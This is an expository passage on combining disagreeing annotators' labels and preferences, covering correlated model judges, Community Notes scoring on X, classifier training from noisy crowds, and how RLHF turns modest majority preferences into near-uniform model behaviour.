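Choosing models from different developers is a common remedy. Two models both accept a false claim with probability

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which each accepts false claims. If both rates are 30%, reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the result from 16.6% to 14.5%. Reducing both error rates to 25% and leaving ρ alone lowers it to 13.0%.

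*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that pairing models from different families reduces ρ by about this much. The study tested 15 models, reading each model's judgment from its internal activity as well as from its written answers. With one method of reading the internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the rate of shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A project choosing a second judge would usually gain more from picking an accurate model than from picking one from a different family.

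### Whose views model labels represent

Models that tend to agree with one another might all be repeating the views of one section of the public. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) tested this on four datasets about toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. Three models labelled each text under three differently worded prompts, producing 75,223 labels. The researchers compared these with labels from individual people whose gender, education and, in three datasets, race were recorded.

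They found little consistent bias. The estimated probabilities of agreeing with a given group ranged only from 0.46 to 0.55, and the direction changed between datasets. Models agreed more with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, for example, but more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. Disagreement among the annotators predicted model agreement much better than group membership did, with models matching individual annotators less often on texts that had divided them.

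Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representation of particular groups is not a substantial concern, but their data support this only for average agreement with broad groups in English. They combined all non-white annotators into one category, and a model could match two groups equally often overall while missing the few coded insults that only one of them recognises. The three models also usually leaned the same way within a dataset, so adding a second would usually not have corrected the first one's lean.

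### Dependent annotators and schools of thought

Some statistical models estimate the labels and the dependence between annotators at the same time. Suppose one annotator is right 80% of the time and disagrees with five others, who are each right 70% of the time. If the five err independently, their combined weight is 5 × log(0.7/0.3) = 4.24, compared with log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for the one annotator, and their answer is 95% likely to be correct. But if the five always give the same answer because they learned from the same guide, they are equivalent to a single annotator with a weight of 0.85, and the annotator who disagrees with them is 63% likely to be correct.

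*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which assuming independence gives near-certainty about the wrong label even though every annotator's individual reliability is correct. An *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets, adds a term for each pair of annotators:

$$P(x\mid y)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i^{(y)}x_i+\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}^{(y)}x_ix_j\Big).$$

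Here *y* is the true class and each vote *x* is +1 or −1. The *h* terms describe how each annotator leans when the class is *y*, and a positive *W* means two annotators agree more often than their separate leanings would produce. If *W* is the same for both classes, the result is still a weighted vote, but the weights discount redundant agreement. If *W* differs between classes, which annotators agree with each other is also evidence about the label.

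Nine judges form 36 pairs, which means 72 pair terms if each class has its own set, so the method needs many items. It also cannot identify by itself which source of agreement is the truth. In the previous section's example, seven of ten annotators thought a slang phrase was harmless, while three recognised an insult. A model with pair terms can treat each group as a bloc and stop the seven from gaining nearly all the weight, but the labels alone cannot establish which group understands the phrase.

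Models with several *schools of thought* allow an item to have more than one correct label. They group annotators who answer alike, and estimate each group's labels and how often each member departs from them. An early example is Tian and Zhu's *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought* (2012). Ivey and colleagues' NUTMEG instead uses background information that a project already has about its annotators. In the slang example, such a model could return two labels for each of the 30 disputed comments and one for each of the other 70. The three consistent dissenters would keep their influence, while an annotator who clicked at random would fit neither group and lose influence.

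This suits real differences of view, but a group that shares a misreading also looks like a school of thought. A project that needs a single label still has to choose between the groups. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) does this by having models vote within clusters and then giving each cluster one vote. If seven models in one cluster say "yes" and two models in separate clusters say "no", a plain vote gives "yes" by seven to two, and the two-stage vote gives "no" by two to one. The two-stage vote is an improvement if the seven share an error, but if the other two are bad forecasters, it lets them decide the result.

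### Surprisingly popular answers

The *surprisingly popular* rule (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same answers and predictions as the Bayesian Truth Serum, but to choose a label rather than to set payments. It picks the answer that is more common than people predicted.

Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people assume it is Philadelphia because that is the state's most famous city. Suppose 65% answer "yes" and predict that 80% of people will agree with them. The other 35% know the right answer but also know that the mistake is common, so they predict that 70% will say "yes".

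| | Actual share | Average prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 65% | 0.65 × 80 + 0.35 × 70 = 76.5% | −11.5 points |
| "No" | 35% | 23.5% | +11.5 points |

"No" is surprisingly popular, so the rule picks it although it lost the vote.

Let *a* be the share of people who would say "no" if Philadelphia were not the capital, and *b* the share who would say "no" if it were, with *a* greater than *b*. Someone who gives probability *q* to its not being the capital should predict that the share saying "no" will be *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*. Unless everyone is certain, the average prediction lies between *b* and *a*. The actual share is *a*, which is above the average prediction, if Philadelphia is not the capital, and *b*, which is below it, if Philadelphia is the capital.

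Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 two-option questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote.

The rule can help the three annotators who know the slang phrase. If the other seven expect only 5% of people to call it abusive, and the three expect 40%, the average prediction is 15.5%. The actual share is 30%, which is higher than predicted, so the rule chooses "abusive". But suppose the phrase is harmless and the three believe a false rumour that they think few others have heard. All ten votes and predictions would be the same, and the rule would choose the wrong label. It relies on people predicting others' answers realistically in each case, and on the minority's confidence coming from knowledge.

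Small panels are a problem for the surprisingly popular rule, as they are for the Bayesian Truth Serum. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) had only three models, so it averaged their predicted distributions of marks instead and treated the results as exploratory. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) calculates the predictions from how often models' answers occur together, and constructs a case in which majority vote is right with probability 7/8 and the surprisingly popular rule with probability 3/4. The rule is also unsuitable for questions with no correct answer. On the Fox News tweet, it would return whichever opinion was more popular than people had predicted.

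### Community Notes

The social network X, formerly Twitter, decides which fact-checks to display by combining ratings from people with opposing views. Contributors to its Community Notes programme write short notes on posts that may mislead, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X originally used a form of majority rule. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) gives the threshold as 84% of raters marking the note helpful.

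On 28 February 2022 the company switched to a method that removes the effect of viewpoint. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give the core equation for the rating that person *u* gives note *n*:

$$r_{un}=\mu+h_u+i_n+f_u\,g_n.$$

Ratings take the values 1, 0.5 and 0. In the model, μ is the general average, and *h* is the rater's tendency to call any note helpful. The factors *f* and *g* place raters and notes on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from which raters rate alike, without using their stated politics. The term *i* is the support a note gets after these effects are removed. X displays the note if *i* is at least 0.40.

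Suppose two notes each have 100 raters from two opposed camps (*f* = −1 and *f* = +1), with μ = 0.3 and *h* = 0. The first note has 90 raters from one camp, all of whom find it helpful, and 10 from the other, two of whom find it helpful.

- For the first note, the camps' averages are 1.0 and 0.2. Solving 0.3 + *i* − *g* = 1.0 and 0.3 + *i* + *g* = 0.2 gives *i* = 0.30 and *g* = −0.40. X does not display it, although 92% of its raters found it helpful.
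- For the second note, 75% of each camp find it helpful. This gives *i* = 0.45 and *g* = 0, and X displays it.

The old threshold of 84% would have reversed both decisions. The real algorithm also penalises large values when fitting the equation, so its estimates would differ somewhat from these.

The method assumes that agreement between opposed camps signals a good note. It therefore blocks errors that only one camp makes, but it lets through errors that both share and withholds a correct note that one camp refuses to accept. It also places viewpoints on a single scale, so a minority whose disagreement doesn't follow the main divide gets no special protection. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that X chose one dimension to avoid fitting noise when there were few contributors. Coverage is also low. Bertani and colleagues cite figures showing that only about 13%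 of posts with at least one note have a note on display, and that these notes take an average of 26 hours to appear.

Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it, covering 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. The inferred viewpoints became less sharply divided into two camps, including among contributors active in both periods. Ten independent evaluators scored a sample of 80 notes from each period. The later notes had a higher average score (28.8 against 15.5), but with samples of this size the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.155).

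Organised groups may still influence the outcome. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that earned helpful status within about three hours. The target of the note then asked more than 160,000 subscribers on another platform to rate it down. The note lost that status about a day later, though the timing doesn't prove that the campaign was the cause.

### Scoring raters by the final outcome

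Community Notes also rewards raters for agreement, through a score called Rating Impact that Twitter introduced in September 2022 and that is in daily use. New contributors start at zero and need five points before they can write notes. According to the rule that Social Media Today quotes, the score rises when a contributor rates a note before it has a status and the rating matches the status it later gets. The score falls when the rating is the opposite of that status.

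Another score determines whose ratings count. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* defines it as

$$\frac{s-10h}{t},$$

where *t* is the number of eligible ratings a person has made, *s* is the number that matched the final status, and *h* is the number of extremely abusive notes the person called helpful. The final round of scoring ignores anyone below 0.66. A rater who matched on 24 of 40 notes scores 0.60 and drops out. Only ratings from a note's first 48 hours are eligible, and normally only those made before it receives a status, so nobody can earn points by copying a published result. People can still guess the result.

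This documentation is undated and X changes its scoring often, so the cut-offs may have changed. A public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, mentions a new scoring pilot that X announced in November 2025.

A note's final status already corrects for viewpoint, so rewarding raters for matching it differs from rewarding them for siding with the majority. A rater who backs every note from the larger camp will often get the status wrong. But a rater who is the only one to know that a widely liked note is false still loses points for saying so.

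Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after 1 October 2022 to look for effects on raters. The share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their actual ratings and those predicted from their viewpoints fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of the smaller camp's ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else's.

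These changes are consistent with entrenchment, but they may have other causes. X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, and Elon Musk bought the company on 27 October 2022. The link between viewpoint and rating could also have weakened because people had begun to judge notes on their merits. Bertani and colleagues interpret a similar decline this way, and the decline they found began in March 2022, six months before Rating Impact existed. Fairer judgment does not as easily explain the drop in ratings of controversial notes, which is perhaps better evidence that raters were protecting their scores.

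Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable they are instead of how often they match the outcome. Their method fits the equation above, measures how far each rater's ratings typically fall from its predictions, and gives more weight to raters with small deviations. A rater who consistently disagrees with the majority can keep full influence. In tests on later data, the median error in predicting the next week's ratings fell by 28%, and the mean error by 6%. But predicting ratings is a different goal from identifying accurate notes, and a rater who follows a party line without reading the notes may be very predictable.

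## Training a classifier on several annotators' labels

The methods described so far combine labels for items people have already judged. To label new items automatically, a developer trains a classifier and must decide what it should learn when annotators disagree.

### Four training targets

Suppose 20% of annotators consistently judge a certain kind of swearing abusive, and the rest judge it harmless. A developer can train the classifier on the majority label, on the share of votes each label received, on an estimate of the true label, or on each annotator's labels separately.

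A *soft label* expresses the spread of votes as a probability, in this case 0.2 for "abusive". Training typically minimises the cross-entropy, which for such a comment is

$$-0.2\log p - 0.8\log(1-p),$$

where *p* is the classifier's probability of abuse. The minimum is at *p* = 0.2, so the classifier learns to reproduce the spread. Using each vote as a separate training example has the same effect, as Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) point out in *Learning From Crowds*.

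Estimating the true label usually moves the training target further from the minority's label. If five annotators are each 80% reliable and split four to one, and both labels are equally common, the Dawid–Skene method gives the minority's label a probability of 1.5%, compared with its 20% share of the votes.

| Training target | Classifier's probability of abuse | What remains of the 20% view |
|---|---|---|
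| Majority label | Near 0% | Nothing |
| Soft label | 20% | A probability, though the final label is still "harmless" |
| Estimated truth | About 1.5% in the example | Almost nothing, and its holders may lose weight on other items |
| Each annotator separately | High for the 20%, low for the others | All of it, until someone combines the outputs |

Like the votes it summarises, a soft label does not show whether people disagreed out of carelessness or conviction.

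A classifier can learn to give correct labels even when only 20% of its training labels are correct. Guan and colleagues changed 80% of the training labels on images of handwritten digits to a randomly chosen wrong digit. The trained network misread only 8.23% of new images, compared with 1.01% when all the training labels were correct. The correct digit was still the most common label, with 20% of the labels compared with about 9% for each of the nine wrong digits. If all the wrong labels for each digit had been the same, the network would have learned the wrong digit.

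### Estimating reliability and training together

Raykar and colleagues worked on software for finding cancer in medical images. Developers often train such software on several radiologists' opinions because confirming a cancer takes a biopsy. The researchers' method adds a classifier to the Dawid–Skene loop. In each round, it also trains the classifier on the current estimates of which lesions are malignant, then updates those estimates using both the radiologists' labels and the classifier's predictions.

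If μ is the probability that a lesion is malignant, the update is

$$\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = w^\top x + c + \sum_j y_j\left[\log\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}+\log\frac{\beta_j}{1-\beta_j}\right].$$

Here *y* is 1 if radiologist *j* called the lesion malignant and 0 otherwise, α and β are that radiologist's reliabilities on malignant and benign lesions, and *c* is a constant. The term *w*ᵀ*x* is the classifier's score, calculated from measurements of the lesion. The formula adds this score to the weighted votes as if the classifier were another radiologist.

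The classifier's predictions therefore affect how reliable each annotator is rated. Suppose two radiologists, both rated 70% reliable, disagree about a lesion. Their votes cancel out, so if the classifier puts the probability of cancer at 90%, the new estimate is also 90%. In the next round, the radiologist who called the lesion malignant gets credit for 0.9 of a correct answer and the other for 0.1. This works well when mistakes are random, because the classifier finds no pattern in them and its predictions agree more often with the careful radiologist.

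A shared error, by contrast, often follows a pattern that the classifier can learn. In the earlier slang example, one annotator from the larger group outweighed three from the smaller one, and a new comment came out as 89% likely to be harmless. Suppose the comment contains the slang phrase, and a classifier trained on the majority's labels gives it a 1% probability of abuse. This prediction adds as much weight as another annotator from the larger group, and raises the probability of "harmless" to 99.9%. The majority's opinion is now counted twice, because the classifier learned about the phrase from the majority's labels.

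Raykar and colleagues compared classifiers trained on three kinds of label. The table shows each classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a random malignant lesion higher than a random benign one.

| Images and annotators | Majority labels | Joint method | Biopsy results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, two simulated experts and three novices | 0.882 | 0.913 | 0.915 |
| Mammograms, one simulated expert and seven novices | 0.884 | 0.906 | 0.915 |
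| Breast MRI scans, four real radiologists | 0.828 | 0.879 | 0.909 |

On the mammograms, the joint method did nearly as well as training on biopsy results. In a separate comparison, it also did better than estimating the true labels first and then training on them (0.905 against 0.884). But the simulated radiologists made independent errors, as the method assumes, so the real radiologists provide a better test, although they labelled only 75 lesions.

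### A confusion matrix for each annotator

Neural networks can use the same idea. The network predicts the true class, and each annotator's confusion matrix converts that prediction into a prediction of the annotator's label.

Suppose the network gives a comment a 90% probability of being abusive. One annotator marks 60% of abusive comments and 5% of harmless ones as abusive, so the predicted probability that she will call this comment abusive is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.545. Training compares this prediction with her actual label and adjusts both the network and her matrix. If she answered "harmless", the loss is −log 0.455 = 0.79. Without the matrix, it would be −log 0.1 = 2.30, and training would push the network harder to change its prediction. The matrix helps if she often overlooks abuse, but it can also lead the model to treat a minority's consistent view as habitual error.

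*Trustable Co-label Learning from Multiple Noisy Annotators* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the network's probabilities by those from the annotators' labels, divides by how common each class is, and re-estimates every confusion matrix from the result. An overconfident network would have too much influence, so the method first corrects its confidence with a small set of gold labels. In one test, this correction raised the network's accuracy from 30.09% to 43.29% in the first round. A small gold set may still contain no examples of a particular shared error.

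An annotator's mistakes also vary from item to item, which a single matrix per person cannot represent. In *Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) calculate that with 10,000 items, three labels per item and ten classes, a separate matrix for every label would mean estimating 3 million numbers from 30,000 labels. They instead train one network on everybody's mistakes, adjust its last layer for each annotator, and borrow information from annotators with similar patterns. The last step matters for a minority because the estimate for an annotator with few labels would otherwise stay close to a pattern that mostly reflects other people.

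### Learn2Agree

Confusion matrices assume a true class. *Learn2Agree* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) considers medical judgments that may have no objective truth, such as whether a person with chronic pain is moving in a guarded way. It trains a classifier to agree with its annotators as closely as possible.

Wang and colleagues' system has two parts, which they call streams. One is a classifier that learns from all the annotators' labels. The other predicts the share of annotators who would give the positive label. Wang and colleagues call this share the agreement level, although both 0 and 1 mean that everyone agrees and 0.5 means an even split.

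The second stream turns its prediction into an *agreement indicator* *ỹ* between 0 and 1, which shifts the classifier's probability *p* to

$$\tilde p = \frac{p\,e^{\lambda(\tilde y-0.5)}}{p\,e^{\lambda(\tilde y-0.5)}+(1-p)\,e^{\lambda(0.5-\tilde y)}}.$$

The constant λ sets the strength of the shift, and Wang and colleagues used λ = 3. If the classifier's probability is 0.40 and the indicator is 0.8, the exponents are 0.9 and −0.9, so

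$$\tilde p = \frac{0.40\times 2.46}{0.40\times 2.46+0.60\times 0.407} = \frac{0.984}{1.228} = 0.80.$$

The shift multiplies the odds by about six, which changes the answer from "no" to "yes". An indicator of 0.5 leaves the odds unchanged, and an indicator of 0.2 divides them by six, which reduces a probability of 0.20 to 0.04.

Training can keep this shift from exaggerating majorities, because the loss compares the *shifted* probability with every annotator's label. If 20% of annotators gave the positive label and the indicator is 0.2, the classifier can learn an unshifted probability of 0.60, which the formula reduces to 0.20.

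The loss for the second stream may favour the majority more directly. For a true share α and a predicted share *ŷ*, the paper gives it as

$$\max\big[\alpha(\hat y-\alpha),\ (\alpha-1)(\hat y-\alpha)\big].$$

When annotators are unanimous, this loss is zero whatever the prediction, which suggests that the printed formula has a sign reversed. With the usual sign for this type of loss, if the true share is 0.8, predicting 0.7 gives a loss of 0.08 and predicting 0.9 gives a loss of 0.02, so training would push predictions towards unanimity.

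Wang and colleagues tested the system on two datasets. In the first, four experts watched people with chronic pain exercising and marked each moment when the person showed protective behaviour, such as hesitation. The second contained bone X-rays that a radiologist had marked as normal or abnormal. Each X-ray had only one public label, so the researchers simulated three more annotators, whose kappas with the radiologist were 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70.

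They measured success with an *agreement ratio*, which is roughly the classifier's average kappa with the annotators divided by the annotators' average kappa with one another. Some versions used an ordinary loss with a correction for rare classes, and others used a loss that falls as kappa rises.

| Training method | Chronic-pain movements | Bone X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label, ordinary loss | 1.0417 | 0.7616 |
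| Majority label, kappa loss | 1.0452 | 0.7638 |
| All labels, ordinary loss | 1.0189 | 0.7665 |
| All labels, kappa loss | 1.0407 | 0.7751 |
| Learn2Agree, kappa loss | 1.0547 | 0.7801 |
| Annotator with the highest ratio | 1.0447 | 1.0679 |

Learn2Agree scored highest among the training methods on both datasets, but it beat the better majority-label version by only 0.0095 and 0.0163, and the paper reports no margins of error. On the X-rays, its predictions agreed with the annotators' labels much less than those labels agreed with one another. Three of the four X-ray annotators' label sets were noisy copies of the first, so there were no real differences of view to preserve.

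The study measured success by agreement with annotators, so it cannot show whether Learn2Agree is accurate. Both accurate and inaccurate classifiers can have a ratio above 1. If annotators are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, they agree with one another on 68% of items, while a classifier that is always right agrees with each of them on 80%, which puts its ratio above 1. But if all four experts misjudge the same movement, a classifier that repeats their mistake scores higher than one that labels the movement correctly.

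### One output for each annotator

A classifier can learn annotators' conflicting views if it has a separate output for each annotator. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran took this approach in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022). Developers can train a separate model for each annotator or, to use less computation, attach all the outputs to one shared network.

Guan and colleagues used a shared network with an output for each of 31 doctors. They trained each doctor's output only on the photographs that doctor had graded. They then weighted the outputs so that the combined outputs of doctors who had not graded a photograph predicted the average grade from those who had. A doctor's output therefore gained weight if it helped predict colleagues' grades, which rewards agreement. It could also gain weight by making different mistakes from the others. The most accurate of the five versions they tested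 gave each doctor a fixed weight. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they measured accuracy against gold labels, which three specialists had agreed on after discussion.

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets a developer decide whose predicted opinions count. The model predicts how individual annotators would label a new item, using details such as their race, politics and religion. The developer then chooses the mix of people on a simulated jury. On a random jury of twelve, people with the 20% view would typically hold two or three seats and be outvoted, but the developer can give them a majority by reserving seven seats for them.

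Annotators who have labelled few items are hard to model individually. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Beyond Majority Voting* (not the paper of the same title in the previous section). In one of its datasets, eleven annotators marked posts in Nigerian Pidgin as positive, negative or neutral, but one labelled 7,982 posts and another only 676. The researchers therefore grouped annotators with similar labels, usually into three clusters, and trained on the clusters.

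They compared the methods on 15 datasets that had enough annotators to group. Training a model for each annotator and taking a majority vote of the predictions beat training on majority labels on only 7 of the 15. Training a model for each cluster of annotators beat training on majority labels on 11.

Some of these gains probably come from comparison models that failed to train. The score was macro-F1, which averages F1 over the three classes. On the Mozambican Portuguese data, where 66% of posts are neutral, always answering "neutral" gives an F1 of 79.5% for that class and 0 for the other two, an average of 26.5%. The model trained on majority labels scored exactly 26.5%, so it had probably learned little beyond the most common answer. The researchers also used majority labels as the correct answers, so their results measure how well each method predicts the majority label and don't test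 whether it preserves minority views.

### The shared tasks on learning with disagreements

The Learning With Disagreements competitions measure how well systems predict the full range of labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, in which 15 teams predicted the spread of labels for each item, the label each annotator gave, or both. A simple baseline assigned every annotator the most frequent label. The table shows the errors in predicting individual annotators' labels. For irony and sentence pairs, the error is the percentage of wrong labels. For the other two datasets, it is the average distance between the predicted and actual labels, as a percentage of the scale.

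| Task | Annotators | Average labels per annotator | Baseline error | Best system's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 186 | 31.6 | 28.9 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 37 | 23.9 | 15.6 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 4 | 500 | 36.2 | 8.0 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 483 | 34.5 | 12.4 |

The baseline finished fifth overall, ahead of several systems built to model individual annotators. On irony, only the winning system was significantly better than the baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators made the irony task hard, but the sarcasm data had even more annotators with fewer labels each, and systems improved more on it. Errors on the last two tasks may be low partly because the best systems also used the annotators' written explanations, which can nearly reveal the label.

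The two highest-ranked teams gave language models examples of each annotator's earlier labels. The winning team found that these examples greatly improved predictions, while age, gender and other personal details made almost no difference. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), who came second, report in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that combining the predictions for individual annotators also produced competitive soft labels. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether systems can predict how new annotators would label.

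### Choosing whose view decides

If a website needs one decision per comment, someone still has to choose how to combine the predicted views. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) make this choice explicit in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*. Their model predicts how each group of annotators would judge a comment aimed at a particular group, and the developer weights the predictions.

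For example, suppose the model predicts that Black annotators would call a comment aimed at Black people toxic with probability 0.8, and that Asian, Latino and white annotators would each do so with probability 0.3. Equal weights give (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3)/4 = 0.425, so the comment is classified as harmless. Putting all the weight on the targeted group gives 0.8, so the comment is classified as toxic. The weights are applied only after training, so the developer can change them without retraining the model.

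Gupta and colleagues put all the weight on the targeted group in their tests. The model's macro-F1 was 0.65, compared with 0.55 for a classifier that received the annotator's group as extra text. The share of toxic posts found also differed less between groups, by at most 17 percentage points, down from 23. When software predicted which group a post was about, macro-F1 dropped to 0.59.

Annotators can also be in the minority within their own group. One version of the model learned from a single consolidated label per group, and another learned from every member's label. The second scored slightly higher (0.65 against 0.64), but neither has a separate output for dissenters within a group. The researchers also left out three of the dataset's seven racial groups (Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander) because they had too few examples, so no choice of weights can include those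 annotators' views.

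## Training a language model on pooled preferences

Because a chatbot writes its own answers instead of choosing among fixed labels as a classifier does, developers often train it on comparisons. They ask people which of two answers is better, pool the choices, and train the model to write answers that the annotators as a group would prefer. If a modest majority of annotators prefers one kind of answer, the trained model can end up giving that kind almost every time.

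### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, starts with a model that can already answer requests. It then has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and an annotator picks the better one. Developers pool many such choices, usually ignoring who made each one.
2. Developers train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score *r*. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the scores of answers A and B into the predicted share of people who prefer A:

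$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}.$$

Training adjusts the scores until the predicted shares fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

3. Developers train the language model to write answers with high scores, but subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty discourages the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model.

The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the model's probabilities have changed. If training succeeds completely, the probability of answer *y* to request *x* becomes

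$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

### How 60% becomes 98%

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and the starting model gives both equally often. The Bradley–Terry formula fits this split with a score gap of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. Training multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.405/β). At β = 1, the odds become 1.5 to 1, so the model gives A 60% of the time, matching the annotators' split. At β = 0.1, the odds become 58 to 1, so the model gives A 98% of the time.

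| Annotators who prefer A | Model's share of A at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | Over 99.99% |

This is entrenchment, since no annotator has changed their mind.

Whether this is harmful depends on why 40% chose B, which the pooled choices do not show. If the 40% chose B by mistake, the model is now right far more often than its annotators, but if the majority are wrong, the model repeats their mistake 98% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical review from 2026, notes that the standard formula assumes that all annotators share one set of preferences.

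Even a small shared error can grow in this way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers annotators whose judgment changes under stress. If a fifth of the choices come from stressed annotators, who are 15 percentage points more likely to prefer comforting answers, an even split becomes 53 to 47. The score gap is only 0.12, but at β = 0.1 the model would give the comforting answer 77% of the time. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test, and nobody has measured how often it happens.

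### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use *preference collapse* to mean that a trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. One cause is a small β. They calculate that at β = 0.1, a majority preference of only 70% becomes one of over 99% in the model.

Their main concern, however, is the starting model. Suppose it gives answer A 10% of the time, although 60% of annotators prefer A. At β = 1, training raises the odds of A from 1/9 to 1/6, so the model still gives A only 14% of the time. Collapse can therefore favour the answer that most annotators rejected.

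When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two starting models, one answer was often far more probable than the other. Some of this imbalance may come from length rather than opinions, because longer answers are usually less probable.

A larger β can also compensate for a faulty reward model. Reward models often overfit their training data and may exaggerate the gap between two answers' rewards. If the fitted gap is 0.81 instead of 0.405, β = 2 restores the 60/40 split.

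To prevent collapse, Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for varied answers. Their method, *preference matching*, maximises the average of

$$r(x,y)-\log \pi(y\mid x).$$

The best policy is then proportional to exp(*r*), which gives 60/40 in the example regardless of the starting model's probabilities. But removing the tie to the starting model also allowed nonsense, such as an answer that repeated the word "thank" over and over. So the researchers applied the bonus only to answers that were sufficiently probable under the starting model, and kept a penalty for the rest.

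They tested this version on two small models, measuring the divergence between each model's preferences and those of its reward model. In the main results, divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But the text became somewhat less fluent, as measured by perplexity, which rose from 4.82 to 5.64 for Llama and from 6.81 to 7.08 for OPT. The gain also depended on the settings, and at β = 0.1 Llama's divergence fell only from 1.53 to 1.33.

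These results show that the new method matches the reward model more closely, but they are not direct evidence that it matches people more closely. Although the method matches preferences between pairs of answers, its answers were usually less varied overall than those from standard RLHF.

### Pooled preferences follow a Borda count

With more than two possible answers, pooling does not always favour the majority's first choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model's fitted scores rank answers by *Borda count* when its input omits something that affects people's choices, such as who they are. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers compared equally often.

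Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share preferring it to the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% |

A is the first choice of 60% and would beat either alternative in a direct vote, but B gets the highest score. If the starting model gives all three equally often, training at β = 0.1 makes it answer B about 95% of the time. B may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But if C were not among the options, A would win.

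The rule also lets annotators who understand it gain influence by misreporting their preferences between answers other than their favourite. If the 60% pretend to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 40% and C's rises to 50%, so A wins.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, but a few need the information badly. Suppose reading it makes 80% of users worse off by 1 point each and the other 20% better off by 50 points each. The average benefit is 9.2 points per user, yet the pooled comparisons favour leaving the information out by four to one. No method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, however many there are.

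### Protecting the worst-served group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove what they call an impossibility result for a single reward. Suppose a majority group prefers response A to response B 90% of the time, a minority group prefers A 10% of the time, and the majority is ten times as large. In the pooled data, A is preferred 83% of the time, so a reward model that fits that data will badly misjudge the minority's preferences.

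The theorem concerns the loss to a group when developers train on the pooled reward instead of that group's own. Under the paper's assumptions, the loss for a group with distinctive preferences is at least a constant times

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta)}{\beta^2},$$

where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. This guaranteed minimum grows as the group gets smaller or more unusual. The theorem does not rule out a single language model that serves everyone reasonably well, which is what MaxMin-RLHF tries to produce.

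The method first sorts annotators into groups. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the annotators assigned to it, and repeats. During reinforcement learning, it updates the language model to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest average reward.

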